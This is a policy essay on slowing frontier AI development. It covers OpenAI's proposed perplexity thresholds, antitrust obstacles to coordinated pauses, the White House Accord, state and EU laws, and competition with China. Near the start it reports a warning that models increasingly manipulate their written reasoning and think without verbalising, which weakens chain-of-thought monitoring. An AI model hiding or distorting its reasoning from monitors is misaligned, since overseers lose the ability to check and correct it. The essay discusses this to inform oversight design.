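A shared threshold would address companies' fear of falling behind. If every developer stops at the same level until it has met the same safety condition, a company can take longer on safety work without losing its position to a less careful competitor.

On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed basing such limits on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. They might achieve this by finding a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a developer checks the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. In September he had warned that chain-of-thought monitoring was becoming less reliable. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, two of his reasons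 were that models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and that they can increasingly think without putting their thoughts into words.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Suppose it gave the two tokens that actually came next probabilities of 50% and 25%. The natural logarithms of those probabilities are −0.69 and −1.39. Their average, without the minus sign, is 1.04, which is the model's log-perplexity. Perplexity is e to the power of 1.04, or about 2.8. The model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens, so a lower score means better predictions.

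OpenAI published its scores on some of its own code that it had kept out of training. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* give the main figures. The middle column below converts them into the typical probability the model gave to the correct token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

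| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI says appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful chain-of-thought reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Answers to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (expected) | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

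Pachocki argues for a limit based on a general measure because a test for a particular danger can miss an ability that nobody thought to test for. Small improvements in prediction came with large changes in ability, and he says it wasn't obvious in advance which abilities would appear where. He also expects that AI could produce a rush of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and that these could outpace improvements in monitoring.

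Perplexity doesn't capture the gains from reasoning and other training after the first stage, though, and those gains made GPT-5.2 far more capable than GPT-4. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's figures show little difference in perplexity between the two models, which were released almost three years apart. A perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 might have allowed nearly all of that progress.

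The scores are also hard to compare between companies. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. If one company's software divides the passage into 1,250 tokens and the other's into 1,000, their log-perplexities are 0.80 and 1.00. Dividing the loss by the number of characters would fix this, but companies also train on different data, and a model trained on more code will predict code better. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief also objected that the scores are hard to compare. Mint's *Explained* lists this problem among the weaknesses Pachocki acknowledged, along with the unknown lowest possible score. Near that minimum, a tiny improvement in perplexity could mean a large gain in intelligence.

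A company that wanted to evade the limit could choose a difficult test set to make its model look worse at prediction than it is, or stop pretraining just short of the limit and put the spare computing power into reinforcement learning. A common test set chosen by an outsider would help prevent the first. To prevent the second, the limit would have to include direct tests of what the finished model can do, but the ambiguity of those tests led Anthropic to give up its old thresholds. Perplexity might still be useful as a trigger for closer inspection.

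For now this is one company's proposal. Pachocki named neither a first limit nor a date, and The Vanguard USA found no sign that another developer had agreed. OpenAI added on 30 November that passing the first threshold should depend on how well developers can monitor their models. A leading company gives up the most under such a limit because it has to wait while followers catch up, so OpenAI deserves some credit for proposing one. The followers may still suspect that OpenAI would choose a limit that suited its own schedule. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* also doubts whether developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further, would accept a cap.

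### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

Even willing companies have a legal problem, because Section 1 of America's Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. In most cases, courts weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. But agreements to fix prices or limit output are usually illegal "per se", which means courts condemn them without weighing benefits and harms.

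Felstead applies this to four ways of pausing that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett described in *Coordinated pausing* (2023):

- If each company decides for itself to pause, there is little risk, because the law requires an agreement.
- If companies sign a contract to pause whenever any of their models fails a dangerous-capability test, the risk is considerable. A court could treat the contract as an agreement to limit output.
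- If each company signs separately with the same auditor, who tells all of them to pause when one model fails, the arrangement may still look like coordination. Independent and objective tests would give the companies a better argument for having a court weigh the benefits.
- If a law or regulation requires the pause, obeying it doesn't break antitrust law.

OpenAI could publish its perplexity scores and promise, on its own, to stop at 0.70. If it agreed with Anthropic and Google that all three would stop there, it might be breaking the law. Felstead thinks even OpenAI's old promise to stop competing with a rival and start helping it could have this problem, because the rival would have to agree to the help.

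No court has ruled on a safety pause, and judges have sometimes declined to apply the per se rule to arrangements they had little experience of, so a company might win an antitrust case over one. Informal assurance from the White House would offer limited protection, because states and private parties can also bring antitrust cases. Anthropic asked regulators in 2024 for guidance on what safety cooperation the law allows. Clear guidance, or an exemption from Congress, would remove an obstacle that companies can also use as an excuse.

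### The White House Accord

The companies' most prominent joint promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Altman has since said the companies also agreed to establish standards and best practices, and suggested that talks about perplexity could help them do so.

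An agreement of this kind can help when each company would accept auditors if its rivals did too. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, even an announcement without a penalty could move firms from racing to pacing by changing what each expects the others to do. OpenAI cites the Accord as one reason for its four assessments, so the agreement may already have had an effect.

The agreement omits the parts that would matter most in a close race, because it doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI and no court can enforce it. None of the signatories is Chinese. In Gan's model, the audits can make the race safer without slowing it. Responsible Care, which also had no penalties, achieved little in its first years.

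A weak agreement may even replace a stronger promise. On 12 September Altman pledged access like an employee's. When OpenAI announced its assessments two months later, it mentioned the Accord but not the pledge, which Mowshowitz takes as a sign that the company was retreating from it. OpenAI can plausibly claim to meet the Accord's requirement for independent assessment with short projects whose scope it negotiates. If every company can meet the requirement this way, none has much reason to provide the access Altman pledged.

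### Laws that hold companies to their word

Unlike the other remedies, law can punish a company that chooses to break its promise. California's Senate Bill 53 makes large developers comply with the safety frameworks they publish. Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers Of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* describes several further duties. If a company materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Companies must also report critical safety incidents and submit assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Their frameworks must cover risks from models they use only internally, and the law protects certain employees who report problems.

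The weakest part of California's rules is the penalty. Mondaq's *California's New Regulations For Developers Of Frontier AI Models* (2025) puts the fine at up to $1 million per violation, and the stricter duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. For those companies, the maximum fine for one violation is less than a day's revenue. The publicity and the duty to explain may deter them more than the fine does.

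New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The EU's AI Act has larger penalties. Under Articles 93 and 101, the European Commission can order the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover (about 11 days' revenue) or €15 million, whichever is higher. But these powers apply to models that companies place on the European market, so they may not cover a model that a company keeps for its own research.

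California has also used older laws. On 16 November, the day OpenAI signed with its four evaluators, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company over the Hugging Face break-in. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive and its conduct a public nuisance. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI company has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

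If California wins, breaking a voluntary promise could be expensive even where no AI law requires the company to keep it. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures Following Hugging* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 per defendant for each violation. If a court counted only the 80 or so incidents that OpenAI reported to the state, each defendant would owe about $200,000. The state's requests that OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the misconduct are much more threatening. California sued only four months after the break-in, which is fast for a government, but no court has ruled on the suit, and OpenAI released a new flagship model in the meantime. Companies could also respond to a defeat by promising less.

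Lawmakers feel the pressure of competition too. Mondaq's *Charting The Future Of AI Governance* recounts how Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, partly because he worried about burdening California's companies in a global AI race. A narrower law, Senate Bill 53, followed. In 2025 Congress considered but did not pass a ten-year ban on most state AI laws. A law is harder to rewrite than a company's framework, but lawmakers would have much the same reasons as companies to loosen it as AI approaches human level.

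### Rules that would slow everyone

None of the American laws described so far limits the pace of AI development. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, proposes giving the government power to block or deter the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. Penalties would increase with a company's worldwide revenue and with repeated violations, so they would keep up with the growing rewards of AI better than California's fixed maximum does. But unless the law counted internal use as deployment, a company could still use a blocked model to build the next one.

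Amodei has also recommended that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new advanced model to help build its successors, far longer than Anthropic's own 14 days. A rule like this would slow recursive self-improvement directly.

The AI Futures Project sets out four options in *How to pace the US frontier*, starting with the simplest:

- The government could order a temporary pause, for example by making companies spend all their computing power on serving existing models to customers.
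- It could require them to spend at least 70% on customers and 25% on safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Companies would have to publish the safety research, so they would gain little by passing off other work as safety.
- It could forbid them to use any model less than about nine months old for AI research.
- It could set a maximum level of risk, and have outside assessors with employee-level access judge whether each company stays below it.

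The project's forecasters admit that fixed shares of computing power add most of the extra time early on, when it is less valuable. An age limit on research models has more effect when progress is fast. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself should therefore be less bothered by the limit, since they would expect it to change little.

They think a limit on risk would be best if a government ran it well. Their example limit is about 1% a month for each company. If three companies each operated at that limit for 18 months, there would be a 42% chance that at least one would cause a disaster. That is still lower than the project's 75% estimate for a race at full speed. The limit also depends on assessors reliably estimating the risk of something that has never happened, while companies press them for a lower number. A government could use the same judgments to punish a company it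 disliked.

Critics also suspect that the leading companies want rules to keep competitors out. Senate Bill 53 and Anthropic's proposal exempt small developers, which counts against the simplest version of this charge. The charge is more plausible for limits on the pace of research, because a company whose products already lead the market would benefit if nobody could train a better one. Under the 70% rule, it could keep selling those products while the limits were in force. A government could reduce that advantage by setting the same limit on ability for every company and letting those that are behind catch up to it. This would also show whether the leaders supported the rule for safety reasons.

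### Rivals abroad

The hardest objection to an American limit is that it wouldn't bind China. A common rule would stop American companies from undercutting one another, but it could recreate the same race between countries, with each government unwilling to hold back alone.

The AI Futures Project estimates that American models are four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones in raw ability. It expects China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers make much of their progress by training on the outputs of American models and using American algorithms. Slowing the American companies would therefore slow the Chinese ones somewhat. American companies also can't yet protect their models from state hackers, so racing ahead might give China better models to steal. Slowing down and improving security could leave America with a larger lead.

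These estimates come from people who favour slowing down, and the forecast of what China would do after an American halt is especially uncertain. They are still evidence against the claim that any delay would let China win. On these figures, as on Amodei's, it seems the US could pause for a few months without losing to China. A pause of several years seems too long unless China joins in.

The AI Futures Project's fallback is for America to speed up again if China gets close. An American law on those terms would have the same weakness as Anthropic's promise to wait while it is clearly ahead, because both lapse as the rival catches up. By then the models could be much more dangerous than when the pause began. An agreement with China could allow a pause of years instead of months, but each side would need to check the other's data centres, including any hidden ones. The project thinks this would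 need monitoring hardware that engineers have not yet developed to the necessary standard.
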